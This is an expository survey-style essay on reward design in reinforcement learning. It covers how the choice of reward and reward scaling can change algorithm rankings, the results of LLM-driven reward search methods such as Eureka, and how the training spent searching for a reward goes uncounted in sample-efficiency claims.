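An algorithm can owe its reputation to one game even if it uses no knowledge of that game. Exploration bonuses had produced much of the earlier progress on Montezuma's Revenge, but researchers had tested them with different algorithms and amounts of training; one was tested with 1.97 billion frames of training and an older one with 100 million. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added four bonuses to the same Rainbow agent and trained each version for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The baseline explored by occasionally taking a random action.

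On Montezuma's Revenge, three of the bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points and easily beat the baseline. The newest of the three did no better than the oldest. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, except on Gravitar, where the baseline beat them. Across all 60 games, they raised scores on a few and lowered them by about as much on others.

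Tuning might have been the cause, since the researchers had followed the usual practice of choosing each bonus's settings on Montezuma's Revenge. When they retuned two of the bonuses on five other games, scores rose on those five, but the bonuses still helped little elsewhere. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either.

The comparison may understate how well the newest bonus, random network distillation, works. In an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga and colleagues note that they left out other techniques that the bonus's original paper used and that were critical to its score. The importance of those techniques also supports their main point, because some of the published score came from something other than the bonus.

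A bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens is designed to help in many games. But if researchers tune it on one game and report results on that same game, the agent's score partly reflects the choice of game.

### Demonstrations and curricula

A recording of a person playing can help even if the agent never imitates it. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* describes an agent that starts near the end of a stretch of recorded play. Each time it learns to finish from its starting point, that point moves back a little, until the agent can play from the beginning. In the 20-choice lock, an agent that starts one press from the end succeeds half the time. If the start moved back one press at a time, the agent would open the lock from the beginning after about 40 episodes, instead of a million. The agent receives only the task reward throughout, so comparing rewards would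 not reveal the help.

This is a form of curriculum, a sequence of tasks that get harder during training. Reda and colleagues suggest another curriculum for walking robots, in which the motors would start strong and gradually weaken. Programs can also design curricula, but Reda and colleagues cite work in which learning the curriculum took significantly more samples than learning the task directly.

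### Changing what the agent observes

An agent's observations can matter more than any reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had a language model write two short programs for each task, one to compute what the agent observes and one to compute its reward. In each of 30 rounds, their system trained PPO agents with these programs, measured how often the agents succeeded, and asked the model for improvements. For comparison, they also searched for observations alone and for rewards alone. They then retrained the best result of each search ten times.

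In one task, the agent has to place an object next to another in a small grid world, and by default it sees only the 7 × 7 block of squares around it. With that view, the best reward the search found led to success in 19% of attempts. With better observations and the original reward, agents reached 99% during the search. A robot arm that had to follow a moving target showed the opposite pattern. It stayed at 0% with better observations alone but reached 70% with only a better reward.

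Searching for both together was the only approach that worked to some extent on all five tasks, but it was not always the best. The arm reached only 45% that way, perhaps because the observations became too complicated. The search was also unreliable on the hardest grid task, where two of five searches reached 76% and 69% and the other three stayed below 10%.

The measured benefit of shaping can therefore vary widely with the agent's observations, even when the paired runs differ only in reward. In the grid world, shaping would seem to hardly help with the default view, and it would seem unnecessary with the better one.

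The new observations are also a task-specific aid. The programs could read privileged information, namely the simulator's exact record of where everything was, which a physical robot would have to estimate from its sensors. Training 30 candidates for the arm three times each, at 15 million steps per run, also takes as many as 1.35 billion samples, 90 times what one final agent trained on.

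## Can the choice of reward decide which algorithm looks better?

Comparing two algorithms on the same reward can still be unfair, because a reward can suit one algorithm better than another. Suppose that algorithm A solves a task in 80% of attempts with one shaped reward and 65% with a second, while algorithm B manages 60% with the first and 85% with the second. A's inventors, who tried out rewards on A, would choose the first, train both algorithms on it, and report that A leads by 20 points. B's inventors, who tried out rewards on B, would train both on the second and report that B leads by 20 points.

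An ablation, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see how much it contributes, can go wrong in the same way. For example, if an algorithm has a step that shrinks large rewards, and its designers wrote a reward that runs into the hundreds, the algorithm may fail when they remove that step. With a reward in single digits, it might have done just as well without the step, so the failure would be poor evidence that the step is useful.

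In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. They call a reward overfitted to one context if it performs better than some other reward there but worse than that same reward on average across a wider range of contexts.

Overfitting is likely when people choose rewards by looking at results. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way, by trial and error.

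### Ranking thousands of rewards

Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting in Hungry Thirsty, a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water. Each episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is again the number of steps without hunger.

A reward in this experiment is four numbers, one each for when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. In that order, the bare task reward is (0, 0, 1, 1). Choosing each number from nine values between −1 and 1 gives 6,561 rewards. Booth and colleagues dropped those that obviously encourage the agent to stay at the water, which left 5,196.

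They trained Q-learning agents on each of these rewards, ten times per setting, and varied either the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each update). They also compared Q-learning with three deep algorithms: PPO, A2C (another policy-gradient method) and DDQN (a variant of DQN). Each deep agent took several minutes to train, so this comparison used only 107 rewards. People had written these by hand, and all of them described the task correctly at least when the food and water were close together. The score was the total number of steps without hunger during training, so faster learners scored higher.

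The first hypothesis was that a reward can work in one context and fail in another. With the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), Q-learning averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger when γ was 0.8 and 13,000 when it was 0.99. With (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), DDQN averaged about 232,000 steps and A2C only 107. Booth and colleagues had picked out this second reward because the difference was large, so chance had probably exaggerated the difference. In 30 new runs, DDQN averaged about 139,000 steps and A2C about 15,000, still a large gap.

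The second hypothesis was that the best reward differs between contexts. The best reward differed for every pair of Q-learning settings and for five of the six pairs of algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the bare task reward rather than any of the shaped rewards people had written for the task.

The third hypothesis, the most worrying for anyone comparing algorithms, was that how rewards rank in one context is unrelated to how they rank in another. Booth and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on all of them, and about 0 if they agree on half.

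| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
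| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Even for PPO and A2C, the most similar pair of algorithms, only about 62% of reward pairs came out in the same order, ignoring ties. Knowing which rewards suit PPO is almost no help in choosing one for DDQN.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. Each score is an average of ten agents, so two repeats of the same experiment would also rank similar rewards differently. Training everything twice in the same context and correlating the two sets of results would show how high τ could get.

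The table also ranks rewards for a given algorithm, but readers of a paper usually want to rank algorithms for a given reward. If PPO beat A2C by a wide margin on every reward, the choice of reward could not change the winner, even if the rewards ranked differently for each algorithm. The choice can change the winner when algorithms perform similarly, as a new method and its nearest rival often do.

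### How people overfit their rewards

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. They called the participants experts but required only some research experience or an in-depth course, and seven were undergraduates. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. All the available algorithms could learn from the bare task reward, but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

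To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward that each participant had tried. They counted a participant's final reward as overfitted if, with at least one of the three algorithms, a discarded reward led to over 20,000 more steps without hunger in a million training steps. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 (68%) had submitted an overfitted reward. One of them had tried a reward that led DDQN to score about 138,000, but submitted one that led it to score about 1,000.

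This measure is rather generous, because each participant had several discarded rewards and any one of them could win on any of three algorithms. Booth and colleagues also replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings with standard ones, so some of the 15 may have chosen a bad reward rather than one that suited their own setup. Still, the result shows that people often discard a reward that would have worked much better with someone else's algorithm.

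A more basic problem was that 53% of the submitted rewards did not encode the task when the food and water were in opposite corners. The best policy for these rewards was not the best policy for avoiding hunger. One participant reasoned that being thirsty was worse than being hungry and chose (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1). An agent maximizes this reward by standing at the water and drinking forever, which earns 0.3 per step. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was on its own, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

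Mistakes like this can also distort comparisons, because researchers often rank algorithms by their return on the training reward. On that participant's reward, whichever algorithm first learned to drink forever would rank higher. Scoring both algorithms on the task metric would reveal the mistake, but an algorithm that the reward happens to suit would still have an advantage.

### Does this happen outside a gridworld?

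Hungry Thirsty is a single small task, which Booth and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It may understate overfitting because its reward has only four numbers to tune, while a robot's reward can have a dozen terms. But many of the 5,196 rewards are ones that nobody would write, so the task may also exaggerate the problem. The result shows that a reward can be overfitted to an algorithm, but other experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is elsewhere.

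Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example with a realistic robot in *FastTD3*, which speeds up the TD3 algorithm by running many simulations in parallel. They used PPO and FastTD3 separately to train a simulated humanoid to walk, with a reward they believed earlier researchers had tuned for PPO. PPO learned a natural walk, but FastTD3's arm movements were too abrupt for a real robot. The researchers then strengthened the reward's penalties until FastTD3 walked smoothly. With this new reward, PPO learned slowly and walked too slowly to be useful.

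| Algorithm | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Natural walk | Walks too slowly |
| FastTD3 | Abrupt arm movements | Smooth walk |

So which algorithm produced the better walk depended on the reward. The evidence is qualitative, since Seo and colleagues judged the walks by eye.

The FastTD3 paper used the PPO-tuned reward for its other simulated comparisons. That reward favours PPO, so FastTD3's faster learning is more convincing than it would be with a reward tuned for FastTD3. But the paper measured learning speed by return, and it had already found that a policy can earn a high return on this reward with an unusable walk.

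*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a more extreme example from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. An algorithm could therefore rank first by return on these tasks because it found a higher-scoring way to rock in place.

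Ranking by return remains common. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained PPO, SAC and TD3 to make a humanoid copy 13 recorded movements, with the same reward and settings file for all three. Across 65 runs each, PPO's return reached about 1,530, SAC's about 1,260 and TD3's about 1,080. This result is one reason the benchmark now offers PPO with this reward as its default. The ranking may be right, but it would be more convincing if each algorithm had also trained on rewards and settings chosen for it. People who design new rewards will also tend to test them on the default algorithm, which can help it remain the default.

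Rankings do not always depend so heavily on the reward. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compared seven world models, which are learned simulators in which a robot can practise, by training policies in them with several reward designs. The rankings stayed similar across designs, with a rank correlation of up to 0.957, which is close to the value for swapping two neighbours in the ranking. However, the study ranked simulators rather than learning algorithms, so the choice of reward was less likely to favour one of them by suiting the way it learns.

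### Two rewards in one benchmark

Comparisons between papers can go wrong when researchers unknowingly use different rewards, even if nobody has tuned a reward to favour an algorithm. This happened with Meta-World, a popular benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. Its first version had a dense reward for each task, adapted from a reward for picking up and placing an object. A new set of rewards later replaced these without proper documentation, and researchers went on comparing their results with published scores from the old version.

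McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran several algorithms on both sets of rewards, with ten random seeds each. Three of them were at the centre of the confusion: Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE. All three build on SAC and train one agent on many tasks at once, and they differ mainly in how the tasks share parts of the network. The 2024 paper that introduced MOORE had compared all three, but its score for Soft Modularization came from the old rewards and the other two from the new ones. These are the success rates on the set of ten tasks:

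| Algorithm | Published comparison | Rerun with old rewards | Rerun with new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

Soft Modularization came last in the published comparison but first in the reruns on both sets of rewards, followed by MOORE and then PaCo. Mixing the two sets of rewards is enough to produce the wrong order. If we compare Soft Modularization's rerun score on the old rewards with the other two methods' rerun scores on the new ones, MOORE has 83.2%, PaCo 73.6% and Soft Modularization 71.4%, which is the published ranking.

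When all three algorithms used the same rewards, switching rewards changed the gaps between them but not their ranking. Soft Modularization led PaCo by 45 points with the old rewards and 11 with the new ones, so a reader who saw only the old results would conclude that PaCo hardly works. Soft Modularization's lead over MOORE shrank from 10 points to less than 2, which is practically a tie.

PaCo's poor result with the old rewards may also be partly due to its settings. McLean and colleagues took each algorithm's settings from its original paper, and PaCo's inventors had used the new rewards. This would be the kind of mismatch Booth and colleagues found when they changed the discount factor or learning rate.

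The results are less clear on the full set of 50 tasks. With the old rewards, MOORE and Soft Modularization both succeeded about 61% of the time and PaCo 19%. With the new ones, Soft Modularization reached 65.8% and PaCo 58.4%. McLean and colleagues give MOORE's score as 65.3% in one table, which would roughly tie it with Soft Modularization, and 72.0% in another, which would put it clearly ahead.

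McLean and colleagues argue that the size of the rewards explains most of the difference. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward rises to about 1,200 per step on success, while the new one rises to 10. The old rewards also vary much more between tasks. This variation skews training when one network estimates values for all the tasks by minimising its squared error. If one task gives a reward of 1,200 per step and another gives 10, and the network's estimates are 5% off for both, the first task contributes 14,400 times as much to the total error. Training then mostly improves the estimates for the first task.

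Their measurements fit this account. When they trained a basic multi-task version of SAC with the new rewards, its value estimates had much lower error and it succeeded more often than with the old ones. However, the new rewards differ from the old ones in more than size. The old rewards prescribed a fixed sequence of movements, and for some tasks even an agent that maximised them would rarely succeed. Dividing the old rewards by a suitable constant for each task would show how much of the improvement is due to size alone.

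McLean and colleagues tested two meta-learning methods, which learn to adapt quickly to new tasks. MAML did about equally well with both sets of rewards. RL² matched it with the new rewards but did much worse with the old ones. Both use policy-gradient training with a baseline that keeps updates moderate in size whatever the rewards are. But RL² also feeds past rewards into its network, and McLean and colleagues think the large raw values made this network hard to train.

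The new rewards are not neutral between algorithms either, because they were developed with PPO. The designers wanted PPO to be able to learn every task within 20 million steps, and could add terms to a task's reward until it did. They also multiplied the rewards by ten, which seemed to help PPO. This matters when comparing PPO with another algorithm on Meta-World, but it doesn't obviously favour any of the three SAC-based methods in the table.

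McLean and colleagues kept both sets of rewards in their new release instead of writing a third. The *Reward Functions* page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the benchmark explains how to select either set and which earlier papers used each.

### The same task in different units

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the units but not the best policy. It adds no knowledge about the task, so ideally it would not affect learning.

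In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested how multiplying rewards by a constant affects DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, as earlier papers had often done with a multiplier of 0.1 to improve results. They tried a range of multipliers on a simulated cheetah and a hopper, with five runs each. The multiplier often had a large effect on performance, but the effect was inconsistent. On the cheetah, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. The effect also changed when they added layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size. They advised researchers to tune the multiplier whenever they use DDPG as a baseline, because an untuned baseline makes a new algorithm look better than it is.

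Other experiments give conflicting results about which multiplier works best. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found that DDPG did much better on the cheetah with unscaled rewards than with the recommended multiplier of 0.1. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) repeated that experiment with different code for DDPG, and the advantage disappeared, with all three multipliers they tried working about equally well. The best reward scale can therefore depend on the implementation as well as the algorithm.

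Some algorithms avoid the problem by design. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes policy-gradient methods that normalise each return G by subtracting the mean return μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ. If a change of reward multiplies every return by c and adds b to it, the normalised return is

(cG + b − (cμ + b)) / (cσ) = (G − μ) / σ

which is the same as before. If only one of two algorithms normalises its returns in this way, a change of units can alter the gap between them.

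*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) studies a different kind of task, in which an agent adjusts a setting of a search program while the program runs. Dividing the reward by the size of the problem greatly improved DDQN's best policies, but PPO did poorly with either reward. Testing only with the original reward would therefore have understated DDQN's advantage. The size of that advantage also depends on when researchers measure it, because DDQN's best policies appeared early in training and its performance later became unstable.

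Adding a constant to the reward can hurt performance even more than multiplying the reward by a constant. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in simulated robot tasks that never end. This gives every policy the same bonus per step, so the best policy stays the same. Yet almost every algorithm failed on almost every task, even when scored without the bonus. Müller and Kudenko found similar sensitivity to shifting a potential by a constant.

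### Choosing a reward for each algorithm

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice. The first reward defines the problem and stays fixed. The second is a setting of the algorithm, and researchers may tune it to help the algorithm learn, as they would the learning rate. The algorithms being compared could then each train on their own reward, and researchers would score them all on the task metric.

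Comparing algorithms on a single training reward can be reasonable. Someone with a robot and a reward that already works may want to know which algorithm learns fastest from it. An algorithm that copes with many rewards without retuning is also more useful than one that needs its own reward, but testing for this requires training each algorithm on several rewards, preferably ones that the algorithms' inventors did not choose.

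*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a similar approach to compare rewards rather than algorithms. It trained three simple algorithms on each reward, each with 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds per combination, and averaged the results so that one lucky combination could not decide the outcome. That comes to 540 agents per reward, which is practical for small problems but not for a humanoid robot.

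Tuning a separate reward for each algorithm also takes a lot of compute, and it can introduce a new bias. If researchers try 50 rewards for their own method and two for a competing method, their own will probably look better even if the two are equally good. A fair comparison would give both the same amount of tuning, but papers would first have to report how much each received.

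## How much training is spent on designing the reward?

A learning curve usually shows only the final training run. The designer may have trained agents on dozens of other rewards before choosing the one used in that run, and the curve leaves out those samples. When read from the curve, S (the number of samples needed to reach a given score) measures how fast an agent learns once somebody has found a good reward. On a new task, finding a good reward can take far more training than the final run.

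### Reward design as a search

In their experiments with hungry and thirsty agents, Singh and colleagues treated the choice of reward as a search problem. Researchers now call it the reward design problem, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes it as

R\* ∈ arg max E[ F(A_M(R)) ]

The best reward is the one that leads to the highest average score on the task metric. The maximum is over the rewards R that the designer is willing to consider. A_M(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm A produces when it trains on R in the environment M, F is that policy's score on the task metric, and E averages over the randomness in training.

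Computing each value of F(A_M(R)) requires a training run. A single lifetime for each of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 rewards adds up to 243 million steps. The real total was higher because they averaged over several environments and tried several learning settings for each reward.

Tests of a reward that take less compute than training an agent don't seem to work well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how closely rewards written by language models resembled the benchmarks' own rewards, and found almost no correlation between that resemblance and how well the trained agents scored. Another test, which checked whether a candidate reward scored an expert higher than a policy that acts at random, rejected none of about 600 candidates.

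The same paper shows how much success depends on the choice of reward. In one round of a search, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that has to press a button. All eight ran without errors, and PPO trained one agent on each for a million steps. The best agent succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. A paper that showed only the best run would report 89% success after a million steps, although finding that reward took eight million. A team that had written only the worst reward might have concluded that PPO can't learn the task.

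### Eureka and its 400 candidates

The best-known automated search is Ma, Liang and colleagues' *Eureka* (2023). The language model GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the environment's code without any reward. It writes 16 reward functions, and PPO trains an agent on each one that runs. Eureka keeps the reward whose agent scores best on the task metric. It then shows GPT-4 how that score and each term of the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions.

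One search has five such rounds, or 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment, for a maximum of 400 candidate rewards per environment and 11,600 across all 29.

Eureka's evaluation used two main baselines. The sparse baseline trained directly on the task metric, which for the 20 tasks with two robot hands was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The human baseline used the shaped rewards that the benchmark tasks' designers had written. Eureka's rewards beat the human ones on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

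For nine of the tasks, the improvement is based on a normalised score:

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

A score of 1 means Eureka's reward worked as well as the human one. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so that a few huge gains could not dominate the average. The 83% probably includes ties, since it matches the 24 of 29 tasks on which they describe Eureka as matching or beating the human reward (all nine of these tasks and 15 of the other 20).

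The main caveat is that the same task metric is used both to choose the winning reward and to evaluate it. The best of 80 single runs probably scored well partly by luck. Ma and colleagues reduced this problem by training five new agents on each final reward. But in all experiments except one ablation, they reported the best of five searches rather than the average, so a single search would probably produce a somewhat worse reward.

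Other details favour the human baseline. The human rewards probably also went through trials, which nobody counted, and PPO's settings had been tuned for those rewards. Eureka had to use the same settings.

Selecting rewards by the task metric also favors only what the metric measures, which for a simulated humanoid was running speed. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's plain comments on how the humanoid ran. The resulting agent was a bit slower, but most of the 20 people who watched videos of both agents preferred it.

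Ma and colleagues also plotted learning curves for the 20 two-handed tasks and concluded that Eureka's rewards "enjoy improved sample efficiency". This is true for someone who already has the reward, but the curves leave out the training used to search for it. The sparse baseline got only as much training as a normal final run, so we don't know what it would have achieved with 80 times as much.

In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) compared rewards on ten of these two-handed tasks. Agents rewarded only for success succeeded 1.4% of the time on average, against 91.8% for agents trained with the rewards that the best search found. The 91.8% comes from the best of up to 128 runs per task, while the agents rewarded only for success trained for no longer than one of those runs. Luck cannot explain a gap that large, though longer training might narrow it.

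### Search methods on equal budgets

Papers on reward search are hard to compare because they use different language models, training algorithms and amounts of training. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that treats every method as a version of the same loop. In each round, the method writes some rewards, checks that the code runs, trains a policy on each, evaluates the policies, and selects the rewards to revise in the next round.

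The researchers compared six published methods, including Eureka, on up to 21 simulated control tasks. Every method except CARD searched through five rounds of eight candidate rewards, training 40 policies per search, usually for a million steps each. CARD writes one reward at a time and trained only four policies.

REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and none of the other methods consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than the researchers expected given that it used a tenth of the samples. Most of the improvement seems to come from the first few candidates.

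They also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on separately. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating each policy at the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- judging candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation

The way a search divides its candidate rewards into rounds mattered on only some tasks. With 16 candidates in total, results on seven of ten robot-arm tasks were about the same whether Eureka wrote the candidates all at once or one at a time. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results. Ma and colleagues had similarly found that two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32.

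These searches also get less obvious help from people. On three of the four groups of tasks, most methods ranked candidate rewards by the trained policy's score on the benchmark's own hand-made reward. The language model never saw the code for that hand-made reward, but the knowledge of the people who designed it still influenced which candidates the methods kept.

High scores often came with unwanted behaviour. Besides the nine unnatural humanoid policies, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object. Across all the tasks, raters judged the task complete in 75 of 257 video clips and rated the agent's behaviour as unnatural in 11 of those 75.

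This small study had only two raters, who also wrote the paper. They agreed fairly well on whether a task was complete (a rank correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether the behaviour was natural (0.54), so the 11 in 75 is a rough figure. The humanoid result is clearer, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for those tasks were the lowest possible. A longer search may make the problem worse, because each extra candidate reward is another chance to exploit a flaw in the metric.

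### Adding up the samples

The number of samples in a simple search is

rounds × candidates per round × samples per candidate

A reward search with five rounds of ten candidates, at one million training steps per candidate, uses 50 million steps. The final learning curve shows one million of them, or 2%. If the researchers then train a new agent on the winning reward, the total rises to 51 million steps, but the curve still shows one million.

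Some searches use much less training. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *ORSO* that training an agent to the end on every candidate reward wastes samples on rewards that are clearly bad. Their method keeps a partly trained agent for each of 4, 8 or 16 candidates and trains one at a time, for about a hundredth of a normal run. It then measures that agent's task score and decides which one to train next. Promising candidates get most of the training, but the others still get an occasional turn in case they started slowly.

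Zhang, Hong and colleagues measured the total training budget in multiples of a normal training run. At 10 or more times a normal run, ORSO's rewards beat the human-written ones on average. At 15 times, ORSO's task score was 56% higher than that of a search that trained fully on each candidate reward. The human-written rewards got a single normal run, and the comparison did not count the effort of designing them.

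Another way to save samples is to use short trials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) allows up to three trials of 500 episodes before a final run of 3,000, so the search adds at most 50% to the training, a figure the paper reports. But a reward that looks good after 500 episodes may not be the best after 3,000.

| Search | Training used, in normal runs |
|---|---|
| Eureka, five searches | Up to 400, plus 5 on the final reward |
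| Eureka, one search | Up to 80 |
| Li and colleagues, two-handed tasks | Up to 128 |
| BIRD, most methods | 40 |
| BIRD, CARD | 4 |
| ORSO | 5 to 15, including the final policy |
| *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, grid tasks | Up to 1.5, including the final run |

The runs also take time. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each candidate took between 9 and 134 minutes on average, depending on the task. For the slowest task, pouring water from a kettle, training 128 candidates one after another would take about 286 hours. In one type of search on seven tasks, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor helped the language model write a later one.

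Li and colleagues call their method sample-efficient, but they count each candidate reward as one sample, and testing a candidate takes a whole training run. Their method did better with 64 candidates than any of its five competitors did with 128. Testing fewer candidates means fewer training runs, but the search can still use far more environment steps than one long run on the bare task reward. The method also shifts some of the computation to the language model, which processed about 177,000 input tokens (word fragments) per candidate, compared with about 4,000 for Eureka.

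### When the search should count

Whether the samples used to search for a reward should count toward a method's total depends on the claim. For a claim about how many samples it takes to learn a new task, they should all count, because anyone starting on a new task has to find a reward first.

Comparisons between ways of finding rewards should give each method the same total amount of training. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) limited each of three methods, one of them modelled on Eureka, to 884,736,000 samples per task, including trial runs. For the Eureka-style method, the paper evaluated the policy that the search had already produced, whereas the original Eureka trained new agents on the winning reward. Evaluating the existing policy is reasonable if the aim is a good policy, since a lucky run still produces one, but judging the reward itself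 requires new runs.

Searching for a shaped reward can save samples overall if the reward is reused enough times. Suppose an algorithm needs 40 million samples with the bare task reward and 2 million with a shaped one, and that finding the shaped reward took 50 trial runs of 2 million samples each. Training a single agent then takes 102 million samples including the search, compared with 40 million with the bare reward. Each use of the shaped reward saves 38 million samples, so the search yields a net saving from the third use, when the totals are 106 million and 120 million. If the algorithm never learns from the bare reward, the search may be worthwhile even for one use.

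Singh and colleagues had this kind of reuse in mind. They defined the best reward as the one that gives agents the highest average fitness across a range of environments. In their grid, the food and water could be in any of the corners. The same reward had to work wherever they were, and each agent learned the layout of its own grid. In their evolutionary account, natural selection searches for the reward and every later animal inherits it.

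Most shaped rewards are less reusable than that, because they suit only one task and sometimes only one algorithm. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves some effort by keeping a pool of useful reward terms, so the language model doesn't have to rewrite the whole reward in every round. But the pool starts empty for each new task, so these savings don't carry over.

A better search method is easier to reuse than a reward. The BIRD researchers developed theirs by trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, with several searches for each. The figures they list add up to about 7 billion samples, compared with 40 million for a single search, but they only had to do this development once. The resulting methods still ranked first and second when the researchers left out every task used in development, so it would be unfair to count all 7 billion samples toward the next task someone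 tries.

Samples are also faster to collect in simulation than on a real robot. One Eureka search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics cards because the simulator runs very fast. Eighty training runs on a physical robot would take far longer and wear out the hardware. Researchers who search in simulation and then train on a real robot could reasonably report the two sample counts separately, since a combined total would hide how many samples came from the robot.

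### Why nobody counts the manual trials

An automated search launches every training run itself, so the runs are easy to count. People who design rewards by hand rarely record theirs, even though most of them also work by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had published work on self-driving cars. All eight groups that described their design process had started with a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the car drove well enough.

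Part of the reason is probably that the trials happen before anyone thinks of the work as an experiment. A researcher training a car to drive may fix a bug, change the learning rate and add a penalty for jerky steering on the same afternoon, and it is hard to tell afterwards which runs were for testing the reward. Many of those runs also end early, as soon as the car starts driving in circles.

Papers often don't fully report even the result of this process. Of ten papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and time step length. Since the other nine don't fully specify the problem their agent was trained on, it is not surprising that they don't list the rewards they rejected.

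Automated search looks less sample-efficient than it is compared with human reward design, because the human designers' trials are missing from the record. Readers can calculate how much training Eureka's 400 candidates used, while the human-written reward appears to have required none. A designer who tried 20 rewards and stopped each run halfway would have used as many samples as ten full runs.

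## Has sample efficiency improved when the reward is held fixed?

Defenders of the field can give critics a strong reply based on shared benchmarks, where every algorithm trains on the same reward. A helpful reward may make every algorithm's sample count look low, but it cannot explain why the counts fall from one year to the next. If a new algorithm needs a quarter as many samples as an old one on the same game, something other than the reward must account for the difference.

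With the reward held fixed, agents now need far fewer samples to reach the same performance. It is less clear how much of this is due to better algorithms, because researchers have also changed the settings of old algorithms and often use more computation per sample.

### Trends from published learning curves

Dorner measured the trend up to 2020 using learning curves from published papers, without running any algorithms. For each task, Dorner chose a score that an early algorithm had reached and checked how many samples later algorithms needed to reach it. Fitting an exponential curve to the best result at each date gives a doubling time, the time it took for sample efficiency to double.

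| Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Atari, median score over 57 games | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated robots, learning from the simulator's state | 5 to 24 months |
| Simulated robots, learning from images | 4 to 9 months |

The estimated rate of improvement on Atari depends on the target score. Sample efficiency doubled every 11 months for reaching DQN's score, and every 18 months for reaching the score of C51, a stronger algorithm from 2017. At the 11-month rate, the number of samples needed falls tenfold in about three years.

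Meanwhile, the largest projects increased training from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, or from about 39 days of continuous play to about 48 years. The goal of these projects was to reach new scores, whereas Dorner's trend measures how many samples it takes to reach old ones. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with unlimited frames and every 23 months with 200 million. Roughly half of the progress in Atari scores therefore came from using more samples, although both estimates are based on few data points.

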